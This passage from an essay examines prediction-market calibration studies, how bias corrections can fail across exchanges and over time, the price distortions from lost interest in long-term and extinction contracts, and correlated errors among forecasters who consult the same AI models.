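Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University published the other large study in *PNAS* in October 2026. An earlier version is titled *The knowability of the future*. The group collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Kalshi, Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, which uses play money, covering ten years and twelve subject areas. The abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall.

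NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later they became more accurate, mainly because traders got better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections.

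Prices can be well calibrated overall and still have large errors in one subject. Politics made up only 3% of the contracts in Le's Kalshi data, so even a severe political bias would barely show in an average over all contracts. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, for example if prices were too high for technology contracts and too low for election contracts.

The two studies' findings on politics don't fully agree. Le found that most political contracts resolved "no". If their prices were also mostly below 50 cents and underconfidence was the only error, the average price should have been too high. But the Tel Aviv group found that election forecasts were too low. Both results can be right, because Le's political category includes government policy as well as elections, and the Tel Aviv group's data include two more platforms. Still, correcting election prices with Le's slope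 alone would lower every price below 50 cents, and the Tel Aviv group's result suggests that many of those prices were already too low.

### Does the bias last from one period to the next?

Le fits the slopes to the whole data set and writes that their stability over time "is an open question". The *PNAS* abstract describes forecasts pooled over ten years and doesn't mention a comparison between periods. So the studies are good evidence that prices have been biased, but they don't show that a correction fitted in one year would help in the next.

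A correction estimated on one exchange can overcorrect prices on another. In Le's data, the average slope for political markets was 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket, so a 70-cent price on Polymarket meant a probability of about 75%. Applying Kalshi's slope would have raised the estimate to 80%, about as far above 75% as the original price was below it.

Drift within one exchange could do the same. The factor of 1.83 improves a 70-cent price only if the true slope is still above about 1.38. Le has published the slopes for all combinations of subject, time and trade size, so traders can now use them as easily as analysts. The November 2026 midterm elections would be a good test. An analyst could apply the slopes from 2025 and earlier to the prices before the vote, then check whether the Brier score improved and whether buying the favourites would have made money after fees.

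### Contracts on AI

Neither study gives separate results for AI. Le has no technology category, and on Polymarket technology launches fall into a group of miscellaneous contracts. The *PNAS* finding that forecasters overestimated the chance of technology events covers technology as a whole, and it may come partly from questions about whether a product will launch by a certain date, since products are often late. On AI benchmarks, forecasters mostly underestimated progress, so lowering forecasts of AI progress because technology contracts were overpriced would have made the panels' benchmark forecasts for 2026 worse.

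The AI contracts on sale also differ from the questions that matter most. Coinbase's *Science and Technology Prediction Markets* lists contracts on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026, which model will lead a ranking this week and when Anthropic will release a model. These contracts resolve within days or months, so traders can learn from them quickly. Even if we measured their calibration well, we would learn little about the price of a contract on what AI will do in 2036.

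Long contracts have a problem that short ones mostly avoid. Suppose that a trader knows the true probability of an event, that her money would otherwise earn 4% a year, and that the exchange pays no interest. She buys "yes" only if its expected payout, discounted for the wait, is more than its price, and the same goes for "no". Between those two points neither bet is worth making if she has to hold it to the end. The table gives the range of "yes" prices, in cents, that she would leave alone:

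| True probability | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5–9 | 4–22 | 3–36 |
| 50% | 48–52 | 41–59 | 34–66 |
| 95% | 91–95 | 78–96 | 64–97 |

If an exchange pays no interest on traders' stakes, a contract on an unlikely AI event in 2036 could trade at 30 cents when it should trade at 5, and even a well-informed trader would have no reason to bet against it and wait for it to settle. She might still bet against it if she expected the price to fall soon and could sell then. Paying the market rate of interest on her stake would remove the problem. Without interest, the price of an unlikely event can be too high by much more than it can be too low, so a low price on a distant event may not represent anybody's probability.

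The interest traders lose while their money is tied up can distort the prices of long-term contracts. An analyst can't fix this distortion with a correction learned from contracts that close within a month, because lost interest is negligible over a month and those contracts' errors come from other causes. She also can't divide the price by a discount factor, because lost interest only limits the price to a range and doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

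Bets on human extinction fail for a more basic reason, which is that nobody would be left to pay the winner or spend the money. A "yes" contract is therefore worth nothing at the end, however likely extinction is. People might buy one to sell it later, but the next buyer has the same problem. The "no" side doesn't set a useful price either. At 4% interest, $1 paid in 2100 is worth about 5 cents today, so even someone certain that humanity will survive wouldn't bet against extinction until the "yes" price reached about 95 cents.

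Two people can get around this if one pays the other in advance. Someone who fears extinction borrows $100 now and promises to repay $200 in ten years if people are still around. If the lender could otherwise earn 4% a year, the loan breaks even when the chance of extinction is about 26%. But the borrower might also default, so the loan's terms reflect credit risk as well as fear of extinction. Contracts on disasters that most people would survive can pay out normally, but turning their prices into a probability of extinction takes further assumptions.

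### When forecasters consult the same AI

AI programs now produce many of the forecasts that people read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI programs held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in August 2026. If traders and panel members consult a few similar models, their errors may share a source, and pooling won't cancel them.

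Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". At that correlation, averaging three equally good models reduces error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were uncorrelated.

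This correlation overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the probability and the outcome, so luck in the outcome enters every model's error. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters who both give 70% to the same events have errors with a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but takes the human figures from other work. The comparison would be more convincing if those people had answered the same 568 questions.

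Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had passed into the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the three models would later say. But both were moving towards the right answer, and once Spiro allowed for that, the crowd's remaining movement towards the models' forecasts wasn't statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The second set of forecasts also dates from early 2023, before any of the three models existed, so the test provides very little evidence about forecasters in 2026, who use much better models.

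Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models made similar errors, with a correlation of 0.87 between their average errors across five subject areas. Spiro interprets this to mean that the models learned human biases from human writing. After ChatGPT the resemblance disappeared, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

Technology had the largest reversal. Before ChatGPT the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 points, and afterwards it underestimated it by 8. An analyst who kept subtracting the old 25 points would have made the later forecasts 33 points too low. The earlier group had only 16 questions and the later one 8, so luck or a different mix of questions could account for much of the reversal. Spiro also suggests that Metaculus users, who know a lot about technology, may have corrected themselves.

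If people do come to rely on the same models, their shared bias could change whenever they switch to a new one. Suppose the current model overestimates "yes" by 12 points and the crowd absorbs half of that error, so its forecasts are 6 points too high. After some months, enough questions have resolved for an analyst to measure this bias. Then a new model comes out that underestimates "yes" by 4 points. The crowd again absorbs half the error, so its forecasts become 2 points too low, and an analyst who still subtracts 6 makes them 8 points too low. The usual checks for turnover and learning would miss the change, because the crowd has the same members and none of them has learned about their own errors.

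Methods that track a slowly changing bias would react late to such a jump, and AI models change quickly. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and general models are only about six months behind specialised ones. The three models in Spiro's study had Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18, about twice the crowd's 0.084, so their errors are a poor guide to the errors of current models.

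Spiro doesn't compare successive versions of a model, so we don't know how much the biases change between versions. If the biases come from human writing, new models may inherit most of them, and a correction fitted to an earlier version would stay valid longer. But developers now adapt models specifically for forecasting, so they have a reason to remove known biases from the next version.

An analyst can't easily measure a new model's bias on old questions, because the model may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 of the 568 questions as probable cases of this. The analyst can ask forecasters which model they consulted and start a new record when they switch, but she will have no data for that record on the day the new model comes out.
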